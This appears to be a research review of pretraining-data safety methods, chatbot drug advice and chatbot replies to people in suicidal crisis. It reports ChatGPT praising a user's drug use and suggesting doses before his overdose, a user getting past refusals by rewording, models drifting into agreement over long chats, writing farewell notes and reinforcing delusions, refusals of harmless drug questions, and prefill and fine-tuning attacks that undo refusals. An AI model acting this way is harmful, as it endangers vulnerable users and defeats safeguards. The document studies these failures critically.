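| Marks it | "Warning: unsafe. Drinking made that winter bearable." |
| Rewrites it | "Some adults drink when winter makes them feel low. Drinking can bring relief for an evening, but it often makes low mood worse, so it is safer to talk to someone you trust." |

Removing the post removes both its content and its framing. Marking it leaves both unchanged and adds a comment. Rewriting it keeps most of the content but replaces the writer's gratitude with caution.

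Developers usually remove harmful material rather than rewrite it. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes software that filtered out sexual material and removed sensitive personal data before the language model Beam was trained. The report leaves detection tailored to specific harms for later models.

### Scoring and rewriting the pages

In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) tried all three options on models with 1.7 billion parameters. They argue that safety training after pretraining mostly hides what a model has already learned, so developers should deal with harmful pages before pretraining.

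They first had GPT-4o-mini score a sample of web pages from 0 (safe) to 5 (highly unsafe) and give a short reason for each score. To cover the whole collection, they trained a small classifier on about 10,000 scored pages, had a second language model score pages using the same instructions, and took the higher of the two scores. Taking the higher score catches more harmful pages but also wrongly flags more safe ones.

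The scoring instructions assign 1 point for a passing reference to alcohol, 3 for a brief mention of self-harm and 4 for encouraging self-harm. They distinguish mentioning an act from encouraging it, but the score doesn't depend on whether the writer regrets the act. An account of a winter's drinking could easily get the same score whether the writer looks back on it with gratitude or regret.

Maini and colleagues used Llama-3.1-8B, a fairly small model, to rewrite the pages that scored 1 to 3, which produced more than 100 billion tokens of new text. They call this recontextualisation, which means rewriting a harmful text so that it explains its own risks. They had also tried this model as a scorer, and it had given 4 points to an article about a student's robotic sunglasses, with self-harm as the stated reason.

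The rewriting instructions specified formats such as a podcast, a textbook chapter, a teacher's script or a talk between parent and child, nearly always for middle-school readers. The model had to keep the main ideas, explain why each sensitive idea was sensitive, and make every sentence safe to read on its own.

The team's published example starts with a web page about a postcard of a 1920 lynching in Duluth, Minnesota. The page has a factual caption followed by website clutter, such as an invitation to sign in and comment. In the rewritten version, a child asks about the picture, and a parent explains that it shows a painful part of the country's history and talks about racism. The rewrite adds this explanation and removes the clutter, but the opening of the conversation also leaves out the place and the year, and the child describes a detail of the scene that isn't in the caption.

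The model instead turned each page that scored 4 or 5 into a dialogue in which a user asks for something harmful and an assistant politely refuses and explains why. It then turned these dialogues into short articles with a moral lesson. The instructions for the dialogues list categories such as fraud, hacking and physical harm, but not self-harm, eating disorders or drug use.

Finally, the team marked harmful text, but not safe text, with a special token that means "potentially unsafe content". They tried inserting it at random positions amounting to 3%, 5% and 10% of the text's length, and settled on 5%. The token also allowed a new way of generating answers, called SafeBeam. At each step, SafeBeam compares several possible continuations, discards the half with the highest predicted probability of leading to the token, and chooses the most probable of the rest.

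### What each step added

After pretraining, the team trained every model to act as an assistant and refuse harmful requests. All the models then refused nearly everything they should. The team next trained them a little more on school maths problems, which tends to weaken refusals, and measured how often they complied with harmful requests.

| Pretraining data | Requests the model complied with | Change from the row above |
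|---|---|---|
| All the original pages | 38.8% | |
| Only pages that scored 0 | 43.8% | Up 5.0 points |
| Rewritten pages added | 33.6% | Down 10.2 points |
| Refusal dialogues added | 25.1% | Down 8.5 points |
| Moral lessons added | 20.0% | Down 5.1 points |
| Marker token added | About 8% | Down about 12 points |

Removing every page with any sign of harm made the model slightly worse, by five points. Maini and colleagues think a model that has never seen harmful text doesn't learn how to respond to it. That could be right, though the gap might not appear again if the training were repeated.

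They also write that the moral lessons brought the largest gain. The rate with the lessons was the lowest of the first five rows, but adding them lowered it by less than adding the rewritten pages or the refusals had. The order of the steps also affects the size of each drop, because each step started from a lower rate than the one before.

The marker produced the biggest drop when used with SafeBeam, but *Beyond Safe Data* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2026) reports that it is much less effective with ordinary generation. Part of the improvement therefore comes from steering the model while it writes, rather than from changing what it would write without steering. Adding the marker only in later training left the rate at about 30%.

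The evidence that rewriting preserves facts that removal would lose is weak. Average scores on nine tests of general ability hardly differed, at 42.8% with all the original pages, 42.7% with only the safest ones, and 43.5% with rewritten pages added. On TriviaQA, which tests factual recall, the model with rewritten pages scored slightly lower than the others, at 33.0% compared with 34.6% for the safest pages and 35.2% for the originals.

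None of these figures measures how often a model endorses harmful behavior. The test used openly harmful requests, and a model could refuse all of them but still recommend alcohol to someone who asks a harmless question, such as how to get through a hard winter.

### When to begin

A developer could apply these measures from the first token or start them later. In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (January 2026), Sam, Goyal and colleagues compared starting points using the same kind of model and a total of 600 billion tokens. They introduced the measures at the start, after 20% of the tokens (120 billion), after 60% (360 billion), or never. Until then, each model trained only on safe pages.

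| When the team tested the model | Safest start with ordinary generation | Safest start with SafeBeam |
|---|---|---|
| After pretraining | 20% or 60% | 0% |
| After training as an assistant | 20% or 60% | 0% |
| After further training on maths | 20% | 0% |
| Under attack by optimised prompts | Little difference | 20% or 60% |

The recommendation in the paper's summary is to start early, but the results depend on how the model generates text. SafeBeam requires a strong association between the marker and harmful text, which more training with the marker probably strengthens. With ordinary generation, starting with a period of training on safe text seemed to help.

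Sam and colleagues acknowledge that a model that started later also saw less rewritten text, so their experiment doesn't separate the effects of timing and quantity. With ordinary generation, starting at 20% gave a safer model than starting at 0%. Quantity can't explain this result, since the safer model had seen less of the new material, but it may explain why the base model that never started was the least safe. The experiment also introduced the rewritten pages and the refusals together, so it can't show the best time to introduce rewritten pages alone.

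Tice and colleagues found that a small number of documents about AI had a large effect when they came late in pretraining. The two studies used very different documents and tests, so their results don't necessarily conflict.

### Why rewriting might work where warnings failed

Attached warnings did little to stop models from learning insecure code or plausible false claims. Rewriting could do better because it changes the sentences that the model learns to produce. Suppose $s$ is the original sentence, $w$ is a warning above it and $s'$ is the rewritten sentence. The losses are then

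$$L_{\text{marked}} = -\log p(s \mid w) \qquad L_{\text{rewritten}} = -\log p(s')$$

Training on the marked page makes the model more likely to produce "Drinking made that winter bearable" after a warning, and some of that increase can carry over to situations without a warning. The rewritten page omits the sentence, so the model isn't trained to predict it.

A stricter rule requires every sentence to be safe on its own, so that praise for something harmful can't be separated from the caution about it. Without this rule, a page could open with a good explanation and still contain a paragraph that praises drinking, which a model might later reproduce alone. Developers also cut long pages into pieces for training. Li, Tang and colleagues used pieces of 2,048 tokens, so a warning at the top of a long page would be missing from the later pieces.

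No published experiment seems to isolate this explanation. The rewritten pages in *Safety Pretraining* differed from the originals in format, tone, intended reader and writer, as well as in the safety of each sentence. While developing their instructions, Maini and colleagues found that asking for sentences that were safe on their own gave much better rewrites, but they judged the rewritten texts, not models trained on them.

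A direct test would compare three versions of the same pages. The first would put an explanation above the unchanged text. The second would be a rewrite with the same explanation in one paragraph and some unsafe sentences elsewhere. The third would make every sentence safe. If the third version produced a safer model than the second, the improvement would be due to the rule that every sentence must be safe.

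The results of the closest experiment are less favourable to rewriting. Li, Tang and colleagues invented a set of facts about which compounds cause which health effects. Models were allowed to say what a compound does, including its dangerous side effects, but were supposed to refuse to say which compound would cause a given injury. The team trained small models on different versions of the data, then tried to make them answer the forbidden questions by starting the answer for them or by fine-tuning them on harmless material.

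| Treatment of the forbidden answers | Success when the attacker started the answer | Success after harmless fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Rewritten to call the outcome dangerous | 43.0% | 62.0% |
| Removed | 30.6% | 43.2% |
| Removed, with regular safety notes in the remaining text | 7.6% | 2.2% |

Here removal worked better than rewriting, the reverse of the result in *Safety Pretraining*, probably because the forbidden answers were facts. A rewritten sentence can call an injury dangerous but still name the compound that causes it, and that fact was enough for the attacks to succeed. Even after removal, the models could work out many answers by reversing the facts they were allowed to know. Also removing every mention of a dangerous effect almost stopped the attacks from working, but it reduced accuracy on safe questions from 73% to 54%.

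Rewriting may therefore work better for accounts that are harmful because of their attitude than for those that are harmful because of a detail they contain. A rewritten post about drinking can drop the praise and keep the fact that drinking brought relief. If a post gives instructions for something dangerous, adding disapproval doesn't help much unless the rewriter also removes the instructions.

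The safety notes, a form of marking, worked much better than the warnings in earlier experiments. In a larger test on real web text, the program added a note after each passage of up to about 100 words, labelling it safe or unsafe. The model learned to write these notes itself and to stop after an unsafe one. Stopping can interrupt a harmful answer without changing the attitude that produced it. The method also relies on protections that only the company running the model can enforce. When Li, Tang and colleagues dropped those protections, fine-tuning on harmful examples raised the rate of unsafe answers from 7% to 79.5%.

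### The case against removal

The evidence for removing pages is strongest when the danger is specialised knowledge. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) reports that filtering the pretraining data of a 6.9-billion-parameter model suppressed the targeted capabilities, and that they stayed suppressed through up to 10,000 steps of training meant to restore them. A model can't easily reconstruct technical knowledge it has never read, but it could learn to approve of drinking from ordinary pages about parties and comfort, which no filter for harm would remove.

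Filters also remove harmless pages. Gligorić and colleagues tested detectors of hate speech and misinformation on counterspeech, meaning replies that oppose harmful claims. GPT-4 made the fewest errors overall, but it still labelled 9% of replies to hate speech as hateful and 10% of replies to misinformation as misinformation. Perspective, a widely used toxicity scorer, flagged 20% of the replies to hate speech. When replies to misinformation contained quotation marks, GPT-4 wrongly flagged 25% of them, compared with 10% of those without, even though quotation marks should make it easier to tell that a reply is repeating a claim rather than making it. This may be because people quote the harshest language word for word.

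A filter could misclassify a recovery story in the same way. Somebody who writes "I used to think a drink was the only thing that helped" is repeating an old belief to reject it. This is an inference, since Gligorić and colleagues studied only hate speech and misinformation. Recovery stories may be even harder to classify, because the writer really did drink and describes it in their own words, so a filter would have to recognise regret as well as distinguish use from mention.

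When Gligorić and colleagues gave GPT-4 a definition of the distinction, some examples and an instruction to reason step by step, its false alarms fell to about 2% for hate speech and 4% for misinformation, though it also missed slightly more of the truly harmful texts. But having a model reason about every page in a collection of billions would be expensive, and developers mostly rely on much simpler filters.

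Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026), in *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, checked four of these simpler filters on sentences from Common Crawl. Two linguistics students reviewed 500 sentences and would have kept 88.5% of those that the filters flagged. One filter flagged a description of how doctors examine warts, while an advertisement for cannabis sweets passed all four. The 88.5% isn't a general error rate, because the team deliberately chose many sentences on which the systems disagreed, and all the sentences came from documents selected for a study of gender and origin. In 16 cases, the students wanted to keep a sentence because it was first-person testimony.

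Even a perfect filter might remove something useful. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained one-billion-parameter models on a fixed amount of clean web text plus varying amounts of text from 4chan, a forum known for abusive posts. The share of 4chan text ranged from 0% to 25%. They scored the toxicity of the models' writing from 0 to 100, before and after trying to suppress that toxicity.

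| Treatment after pretraining | No 4chan text | 10% 4chan text |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 |
| Instruction to be respectful | 32.1 | 29.1 |
| Training on better and worse answers | 38.9 | 27.5 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 |

Steering means shifting a model's internal activity away from a pattern associated with toxic text as it writes. The model trained partly on 4chan was more toxic before steering but easier to correct. Li, Chen and colleagues think it had learned a clearer internal representation of toxicity, so steering could suppress toxicity with less damage to everything else. Strong steering still made the 4chan model noticeably worse at predicting ordinary text. The benefit peaked when 4chan made up about 10% of the training data and shrank with larger amounts.

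They also tried two earlier marking methods, which state each text's toxicity beside it during pretraining. On the test in the table, these methods reduced toxicity to 22.0 and 19.0. On a second test, the methods barely helped, scoring 28.3 and 30.1 compared with 31.2 for untreated clean training.

This is some reason to keep accounts of harm and rely on later training to shape the assistant's attitude. But abuse on 4chan has a distinctive vocabulary, while accounts of drinking may use nearly the same words whether the writer is grateful for it or regrets it. A model might not represent the difference between gratitude and regret as clearly, and nobody seems to have repeated the experiment with such accounts.

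### What happens to the author's voice

Rewriting a page keeps it in the training data but may remove the author's first-person voice. None of the seven rewriting prompts that Maini and colleagues print includes an instruction to keep the first person, and the prompt for moral lessons specifies the third person. That prompt turns a person's account of their own winter into an example in a lesson for twelve-year-olds.

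Some of these writers wanted to warn people, and a cautious rewrite may do that well. Others were asking for advice, like most of the drug-forum posters Bouzoubaa and colleagues studied, or describing how they got through a crisis. WHO recommends stories of coping because they can help readers, and they may help partly because the writer lived through the crisis. A rewriter that puts a warning beside every sensitive idea could turn such a story into another text about danger. The model would also train on fewer examples of how people in trouble talk, which might make it worse at understanding them. *Safety Pretraining* doesn't test for this.

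However, removing the first-person voice may be part of why rewriting works. In Wu and colleagues' experiment, attributing the sentences to another person reduced their effect by about a quarter, so a rewrite that kept the first person might protect less.

A rewrite that keeps the "I" but changes the attitude can instead misrepresent the writer. "I drank through that winter, and I regret it" would be false if the writer regrets nothing. The writer didn't agree to the rewriting, though they probably didn't agree to have the page copied either.

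A more faithful rewrite would report the account and say whose view it is, such as "One man wrote that drinking had made a winter bearable. Many people feel this relief at first, though drinking often deepens low mood." This keeps what he said and how he felt, but mentions his claim instead of asserting it. It loses his exact words, and attribution alone may give only modest protection. A developer could compare this rewrite with the classroom version by training a model on each, then measuring how often each model recommends a drink and how well it understands a user who has just described a bad winter.

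## Drug-use accounts and chatbots' drug advice

Developers who want to rewrite accounts of drug use will find many of them hard to sort into helpful and harmful. The same writer may describe enjoying a drug, regret taking it, and give advice that could save a reader's life. People also ask chatbots about drugs, so researchers can check whether the answers repeat only the facts from such accounts or also the writers' attitudes.

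### Experience reports and drug forums

Erowid, an educational website about legal and illegal drugs, holds more than 42,000 reports in English on over 800 substances. People submit them anonymously and without payment. Trained reviewers check the reports for quality, credibility and a focus on effects or outcomes, according to *Trajectories of sentiment in 11,816 psychoactive narratives* (Friedman and Ballentine, 2023). These criteria don't include whether the writer approves of the drug.

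Friedman and Ballentine analysed reports on 52 drugs. They trained a model to recognise 28 emotions in Reddit posts, then applied it to successive passages of each report to see how the mood changed. Reports on psychedelics often described beauty and mystical experience, and reports on MDMA were linked to love. Writing about addiction and mental illness was grim, mundane and personal. Reports on the same drug still varied widely.

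Emotion is only a rough guide to framing, though. People may warn others off a drug that made them feel love for an evening, or recommend one that terrified them. A report can also begin happily and end in regret, so no single mood label would fit the whole text.

Reddit's drug forums are more practical. Bouzoubaa and colleagues found that 53% of the 500 posts they studied discussed how to take a drug and about half discussed its effects, while only nine (1.8%) concerned overdose. These shares are approximate because the annotators never reached substantial agreement on such detailed topics. Posts about recovery were rare, partly because Reddit has separate forums for people who are trying to stop.

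None of the team's categories records whether a writer approves of taking the drug. But the forums do contain a lot of safety advice. Bouzoubaa and colleagues cite an earlier study of a general drug forum, which found that most of the support members gave each other was practical help with using drugs more safely.

Anyone who describes their own drug use has survived it, so both kinds of site lack fatal cases unless somebody else writes about them. Careful reviewing can't fill this gap. A model could therefore underestimate a drug's danger and recommend it, even if no writer praised it.

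### The missing experiment

No published experiment seems to have trained a language model on accounts of drug use and then measured whether it endorses drug use. Friedman and Ballentine trained a second model on the Erowid reports, but it only classifies text. After they removed the drug names, it learned to predict which drug a passage described, along with details such as the writer's age and gender.

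Their results do show a problem that a better experiment would have to avoid. If a researcher trained one model on psychedelic reports and another on opioid reports, the two sets would differ in both drug and typical mood. The researcher could instead train one model on favourable reports and another on regretful reports about the same drug, matched for the effects they describe, and a third on clinical descriptions of those effects. The researcher would then ask all three models, and the original, for advice on problems such as stress or boredom, without mentioning drugs.

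It is also unclear how much of this writing reaches commercial chatbots. Olmo 3's training data includes questions derived from Reddit, but that doesn't show how many came from drug forums. The data is public, so anyone could search it for those forums and for Erowid's web address. OpenAI has never fully disclosed what it trained ChatGPT on. SFGATE's *A Calif. teen trusted ChatGPT for drug advice* (2026) reports evidence that the company used years of Reddit threads.

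Without a training experiment, researchers can only examine the outputs of finished models. They can find an endorsement there, but they can't tell which training texts, if any, led to it.

### Stigma in models' answers

Models also pick up disapproving language about drug use. In July 2025 the *Journal of Addiction Medicine* published a study of 14 language models that answered 60 questions worded as a patient might ask them. According to *Unmasking AI Bias* (Walter, 2025), 35.4% of the answers given without special instructions contained stigmatising language. One example of such language is "addict", which many health bodies now replace with "a person with a substance use disorder". Mass General Brigham, the hospital system whose researchers ran the study, reports that targeted instructions substantially reduced the stigmatising language.

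The label is almost the reverse of an endorsement, because it expresses a low opinion of the person who takes the drug. The model may still have learned a framing along with the facts. *Evaluating generative AI responses to real-world drug-related questions* (Giorgi, Isman and colleagues, 2024) cites studies that found stigmatising descriptions of people who use drugs in social media, medical records and newspapers. A model that copies the label could therefore equally have learned it from a doctor's note or a forum post.

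Models copy some stigmatizing terms from the user's message. The review *Opportunities and risks of large language models in digital interventions* reports that models used "addict" and "alcoholic" particularly often when the user had already used those words. But it also describes models that introduced such terms unprompted, and that used respectful language more reliably for depression and anxiety than for addiction. The difference could come from pretraining text or from developers paying more attention to depression in post-training.

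An assistant can also be less stigmatising than the people whose posts it may have learned from. *Exposure to Content Written by Large Language Models Can Reduce Stigma* (2025) compared the most popular replies to 112 Reddit posts about opioid addiction with replies from GPT-4, and found that reading GPT-4's replies could reduce stigma. In one reply, GPT-4 explained that physical dependence on a treatment medicine is not the same as addiction. A model that only repeated the forum's prevailing view probably wouldn't reduce stigma.

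Stigma and endorsement need separate scores because an answer can encourage someone to drink or take a dangerous drug whether or not its language is stigmatizing.

### Tests of drug advice

Giorgi and colleagues took 75 questions from Reddit recovery forums, 25 each about alcohol, marijuana and opioids. They chose posts from early 2023 because these were unlikely to be in the models' training data. GPT-4 and a small version of Llama 2 answered each question, and clinicians rated the answers without knowing that a machine had written them.

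The clinicians gave GPT-4's answers an average quality rating of 3.92 out of 5 and Llama 2's 4.18, and called some answers warm and empathetic. A substance-use counsellor then checked the facts and found dangerous mistakes. Llama 2 had invented helplines, and GPT-4 had not addressed several users' mentions of suicidal thoughts.

The team also had GPT-4 write 100 rewordings of a question about whether someone could safely stop long-term heroin use abruptly at home, which the researchers consider extremely dangerous. GPT-4 answered yes to 23 of the 100. That figure is a poor estimate of what ordinary users would have seen, because the team allowed only yes or no answers, used a setting that made answers more random, and told the model, in a prompt designed to stop it from refusing, that nobody was at risk.

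None of these failures is an endorsement of drug use. In the heroin example, GPT-4 approved of a dangerous way to stop, probably because it misjudged the risk. Its failure to address suicidal thoughts was an omission. Either error could kill someone, but neither suggests that the model learned to favor drug use from the accounts of people who take drugs.

These models are years out of date, and more recent tests are narrower. *Is Safety Standard Same for Everyone?* (2025) examined whether models adapt to the person asking. In one method, the model first listed requests it should refuse from a user with a drug addiction, such as where to buy drugs, and then answered a question with that list in its prompt. It refused to compare the effects of two illegal drugs because a comparison might encourage use, although the list didn't cover comparisons. It did describe the dangers of both.

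*Agentic AI for Substance Use Education* (2026) tested a system built to answer drug questions from regulatory and scientific sources. The system directed users to prevention and treatment instead of giving information that could facilitate harm. About 18% of its answers were too technical for a general audience, and when asked about "club drugs", it missed relevant documents that didn't use that phrase prominently. Because the system was restricted to such sources, its results are weak evidence of what a general chatbot would say.

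SFGATE reports that in OpenAI's own health tests, a 2024 version of ChatGPT scored 32% on realistic health conversations and 0% on hard ones. By August 2025, a newer model still scored below 70% on the realistic set. These scores combine many kinds of error, so they don't measure how often a model approves of drug use, and no published test of current chatbots seems to measure that.

### The death of Sam Nelson

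Sam Nelson, a 19-year-old student in California, died of an overdose on 31 May 2025. His mother, Leila Turner-Scott, gave SFGATE 18 months of his ChatGPT logs. In the first conversation, from November 2023, he asked about kratom, a widely sold painkiller, and said he didn't want to overdose. ChatGPT refused to discuss it and told him to see a health professional.

In later conversations, ChatGPT gave Nelson specific dosages for illegal drugs, helped him plan when to take them, and suggested music to go with them. Some of its replies plainly endorsed his plans. It responded to one plan with "Hell yes", and when he considered taking more of a cough medicine next time, it wrote "You're doing this right."

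Hours before he died, Nelson asked ChatGPT whether Xanax, a prescription sedative, would relieve nausea caused by kratom. ChatGPT warned that the combination was dangerous and told him not to take Xanax if he had been drinking, but it also suggested an amount to take if his symptoms were intense. The toxicology report listed alcohol, Xanax and kratom. Craig Smolin, a toxicologist whom SFGATE consulted, said he would never advise someone using kratom to take any amount of another drug that depresses the nervous system.

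Nelson's mother and stepfather sued OpenAI in May 2026. CBS News' *Their son died of a drug overdose after consulting ChatGPT* quotes OpenAI's reply that the version Nelson used is no longer available and that the company has kept strengthening its safeguards. Accounts of the case rest partly on documents and partly on the family's claims.

| Statement | Basis |
|---|---|
| Nelson died from a combination of alcohol, Xanax and kratom | Toxicology report |
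| ChatGPT praised his drug use and suggested amounts | Chat logs that SFGATE read |
| ChatGPT told him the final combination was safe | Allegation in the lawsuit |
| ChatGPT's advice caused his death | Allegation in the lawsuit |
| OpenAI removed safety measures to keep users engaged | Allegation in the lawsuit |

The logs conflict with part of the family's case. In Tech Justice Law's press release, *Parents Sue OpenAI After ChatGPT Medical Advice Results in Overdose Death*, one of the lawyers says that ChatGPT recommended the drugs without even a basic warning that the mix could be fatal, but SFGATE found a warning in the logs. The complaint itself notes that ChatGPT had earlier described mixing sedatives as "how people stop breathing", according to PPC Land's *Parents sue OpenAI after ChatGPT drug advice killed their son* (2026). It is more accurate to say that ChatGPT warned of the danger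 and then gave advice that ignored it.

Nelson had also drunk alcohol despite the warning, and SFGATE reports that he may have taken a stronger drug related to kratom. The logs can't establish what he would have done if ChatGPT had refused.

### Did the approval come from drug forums?

SFGATE noticed that ChatGPT used a term for levels of intoxication that is common on Reddit. This suggests ChatGPT learned some vocabulary from people who use the drug, though the term may appear elsewhere too. It doesn't show that the enthusiasm came from the same posts, since a model can learn forum slang and still use it in a warning.

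ChatGPT's refusals in 2023 and early 2024 are evidence that exposure to drug-use accounts was not enough on its own to produce an assistant that encouraged Nelson. The earlier model was presumably also trained on forum posts, but its post-training kept it from giving this kind of advice.

The family's complaint attributes the change to GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in May 2024. According to PPC Land, the complaint alleges that new guidelines instructed the model to "inform - not influence" on subjects such as drug use, and not to sound preachy. These guidelines might explain why ChatGPT became willing to discuss drugs, but they can't explain "Hell yes", because it is an attempt to influence.

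Nelson also learned to reword his questions. In February 2025 ChatGPT told him that combining a high dose of Xanax with cannabis was unsafe, then gave him specific advice after he changed "high dose" to "moderate amount". ChatGPT could draw on his earlier conversations, and it tended to match his tone. OpenAI has acknowledged that its safety training can weaken over a long exchange. The approval may also have come from training on users' feedback, which can reward agreement.

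Any of these could have combined with what the model had learned from drug forums. Perhaps the forums supplied the content and an enthusiastic style, and the long conversations made ChatGPT more likely to use that style. One user's logs aren't enough to separate these causes.

### Telling harm reduction from endorsement

Harm reduction means making drug use less dangerous without first requiring people to stop. For example, Giorgi and colleagues cite evidence that giving people naloxone, a medicine that reverses opioid overdoses, can reduce deaths. A chatbot that explains how to recognise an overdose is doing something similar, and can do so without endorsing the drug.

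Refusing every drug question would prevent endorsements, and Nelson's parents want the court to order automatic refusals for questions about illicit drugs. But when ChatGPT refused his first question, Nelson replied that he hoped he wouldn't overdose and closed the page without learning anything about the risk. DoubleBlind, a magazine that covers psychedelics, points out that he repeatedly told ChatGPT he wanted to avoid an overdose. No published study seems to show whether people in his position are safer after a refusal or after careful advice.

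A chatbot can use the terms of harm reduction while giving unsafe advice. ChatGPT praised Nelson's "good harm reduction instincts" in the same reply that encouraged him to take more of the cough medicine. A scorer that searched for safety language could have counted this reply as a good answer.

Scoring the quality of the advice doesn't solve the problem either. *Lived Experience Not Found* (2024), a study of advice about side effects from psychiatric medicines, evaluates harm-reduction strategies by whether they are practical, relevant, specific and clear. These criteria suit advice that aims to reduce harm, but a detailed plan for getting more intoxicated could also meet all four if the user had asked for one.

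A better test would be based on the purpose of the advice and what the assistant approves of. Harm-reduction advice lowers the danger of something the user has already decided to do. It becomes endorsement when the assistant also recommends, normalises or praises taking the drug, but praising a precaution, such as not drinking alone, doesn't count. The invented answers below are all replies to someone who plans to drink through a bad winter evening.

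| Invented answer | Does it lower the risk? | Does it favour drinking? | How to score it |
|---|---|---|---|
| "If you do drink tonight, eat first and stay with someone you trust." | Yes | No | Harm reduction |
| "Great plan, you've earned a drink. Just eat first." | Slightly | Yes | Endorsement with safety advice |
| "If you want to get drunk sooner, drink faster." | No, it raises it | Not explicitly | Unsafe help, counted separately |
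| "I can't discuss alcohol." | No | No | Refusal |
| "Alcoholics always find an excuse." | No | No | Stigma |

The second answer shows why one safety score isn't enough, because its advice about food is sound but the sentence before it encourages the drinking. A test that checked only for approval would miss the third answer. Raters should also check the facts, because an answer can sound cautious and still be wrong about a dangerous interaction.

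Neutral answers are harder to judge because a long list of a drug's benefits can make the drug attractive, even if the answer also lists the risks and recommends nothing. According to PPC Land's account of the complaint, OpenAI acknowledged in its own guidelines that "presenting information alone may be influential". Raters could check whether the answer gives the risks as much space as the evidence warrants and mentions the option of not taking the drug.

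Tests of chatbots' drug advice would also need to cover whole conversations, because a good first reply can be followed by worse ones. Two weeks before Nelson died, someone using his account described an overdose, and ChatGPT correctly called it a life-threatening emergency and urged the user to get help. Over the next ten hours its answers became more accommodating. When the user asked not to hear about the dangers because he didn't want to worry, ChatGPT reassured him that his blurred vision was probably temporary.

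Even careful raters may disagree about what a good answer is. The counsellor in Giorgi and colleagues' study classed one GPT-4 answer as dangerous because it said only that stopping fentanyl at home without medical supervision "can be dangerous", instead of telling the user not to try. By contrast, *Follow the Rules (or Not)* (2026) judged replies to questions about the treatment medicines methadone and Suboxone against the norms of online communities, and flagged some for prescriptive language. A firm instruction to go to a hospital might therefore satisfy the counsellor but break the communities' norms.

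The two groups could also disagree about whether a chatbot should ask the user questions. Smolin thinks a safe adviser has to ask for more information, while human raters in *Follow the Rules (or Not)* objected to a reply that asked how long someone had been using, because the answer might identify them. Neither disagreement is about whether to approve of drug use. A researcher could therefore have clinicians and people who use drugs rate endorsement separately from the quality of the advice, and see whether they agree more often about endorsement.

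## How chatbots answer people in distress

Researchers have tested chatbots' replies to suicidal users on a much larger scale than their drug advice. In August 2026 Transluce, a San Francisco nonprofit that studies how AI models behave, published results from more than 50,000 simulated conversations with 77 model versions from eight companies. The recent models almost never encouraged suicide, but they would still write fiction about it, even when the details suggested that users were writing about themselves.

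### How the simulated users worked

Transluce created 157 simulated users with suicidal thoughts, psychosis or mania, and had them talk with models released between May 2024 and July 2026. The conversations averaged about 20 messages. Transluce tested different models with the same user profiles, so a difference between two models' results is unlikely to be due to one having had easier users.

To make the users realistic, OpenAI and Anthropic scanned real chats with ChatGPT and Claude and gave Transluce anonymised patterns from them, but not the chats themselves. Many of the profiles were deliberately difficult. The results therefore compare models on hard conversations and don't measure how often an ordinary user gets a bad reply.

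Automated judges scored the conversations for 14 behaviours, which Transluce defined with more than 30 clinical experts. Half have a well-understood effect on people in crisis, while the rest, which Transluce added as it went along, are less clear-cut. Transluce checked the judges against human labels. It also released the transcripts so other researchers can score them again, which matters because three of the companies whose models it tested gave it special access.

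### What recent models still do

Transluce found almost no conversations in which recent models endorsed or facilitated suicide. This category counts approval and practical help together, so endorsement alone must be at least as rare. Recent models also did more to connect users with human support.

Transluce's summary gives clearer percentages for delusions and mania than for suicide. The newest models reinforced delusions and mania in roughly 2% to 36% of conversations, depending on the model, while GPT-4o, Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 did so in 69% to 82%. Transluce could test the older models only through the developer interface, and they may have behaved differently in the public apps. For models it could test both ways, the apps were not generally safer, apart from showing banners with crisis resources.

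Most of the remaining problems arose when a model treated the user's situation as a task. Accounts differ slightly on how common this is. Transluce describes "few remaining instances" of practical help with preparing for death, such as writing farewell notes. Axios' *Study: Chatbots are getting better at identifying suicide risk* reports that most models were too willing to help with suicide-related fiction, farewell notes and similar requests when the user's distress should have been apparent. Both could be true if most models gave this help, but only occasionally. Transluce also found recent models still willing to write the fiction, which is closer to Axios' account.

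Support and harmful material increasingly appear in the same reply. A model may urge the user to talk to someone and then write the farewell note they asked for anyway. This is an improvement on older models, which were more likely to supply the note without expressing concern, but it makes simple tests misleading. Suppose 90 replies out of 100 give a crisis number and 30 contain the note. At least 20 must do both, yet a test that checked only for the crisis number would give the model 90%. Austrian newspapers had also printed contact details beside risky articles, with little sign that this made the articles safe.

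*AI Chatbots Often Fail To Help Users in Mental-Health Crisis* (Nix, 2026) reports research in which chatbots were good at spotting distress but frequently failed to refer users to help. Evaluations therefore need separate scores for recognising distress, offering support and withholding harmful material.

### Is a requested story an endorsement?

A story about suicide that a user requested is not an endorsement, even if it makes the death look peaceful or justified, because the assistant isn't speaking in its own voice. But a single reply can switch between the story's voice and the assistant's own.

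| Text the model writes | Who is speaking | Endorsement? | How it could do harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| A story about an invented character | The narrator | No | It may present death as a solution |
| The same story, about a character with the user's job, family and recent loss | The narrator, standing in for the user | No | The user may be rehearsing their own death |
| A farewell note for the user to sign | The user | No | It is practical help with preparing for death |
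| A comment after the story that the character chose well | The assistant | Yes | It presents the choice as reasonable |

The farewell note is the clearest case of a reply that can be dangerous without being an endorsement. Unlike a note in a story, it gives the user words to send as their own.

Role-play is harder to classify, because the character talks to the user directly. Someone who has talked to a character for weeks may give its approval of a plan as much weight as the assistant's own, even though the assistant has technically endorsed nothing. A scorer could reasonably count a character's approval of the user's real plans as endorsement, since the conversation is then no longer about an invented situation.

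Evidence about human readers gives some reason to worry about the stories as well, especially if identifying with the person who dies adds to the risk. Unlike a television audience, a user can ask for a character exactly like themselves and for revisions until the ending feels right. No published study seems to have measured how such a story affects the person who requested it, so this concern rests on an analogy.

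A story may also include real people. Sarah Schwettmann, Transluce's chief scientist, told Axios that during the research a friend showed her fiction about suicide that Claude had been writing. It included a prediction of how Schwettmann herself might react.

Novelists write about suicide, and so do bereaved people trying to understand a death. A model that refused every request for a story about suicide would fail them. It would also miss a chance to help, because stories about people who came through a crisis have reduced suicidal thoughts in randomised trials. A model could instead ask whether the story is about the user and offer to write one in which the character survives. Transluce treats creative writing as a grey area. A useful test would vary how closely the character resembles the user and check whether the model detects the resemblance.

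### Therapists' ratings of an open model

Automated judges can miss what a clinician would notice. In *Independent Clinical Evaluation of General-Purpose LLM Responses to Signals of Suicide Risk*, Judd, Vaz and colleagues (2025) had 43 American therapists and trainees play the user and rate the replies of one model, OLMo-2-32b, a predecessor of Olmo 3.

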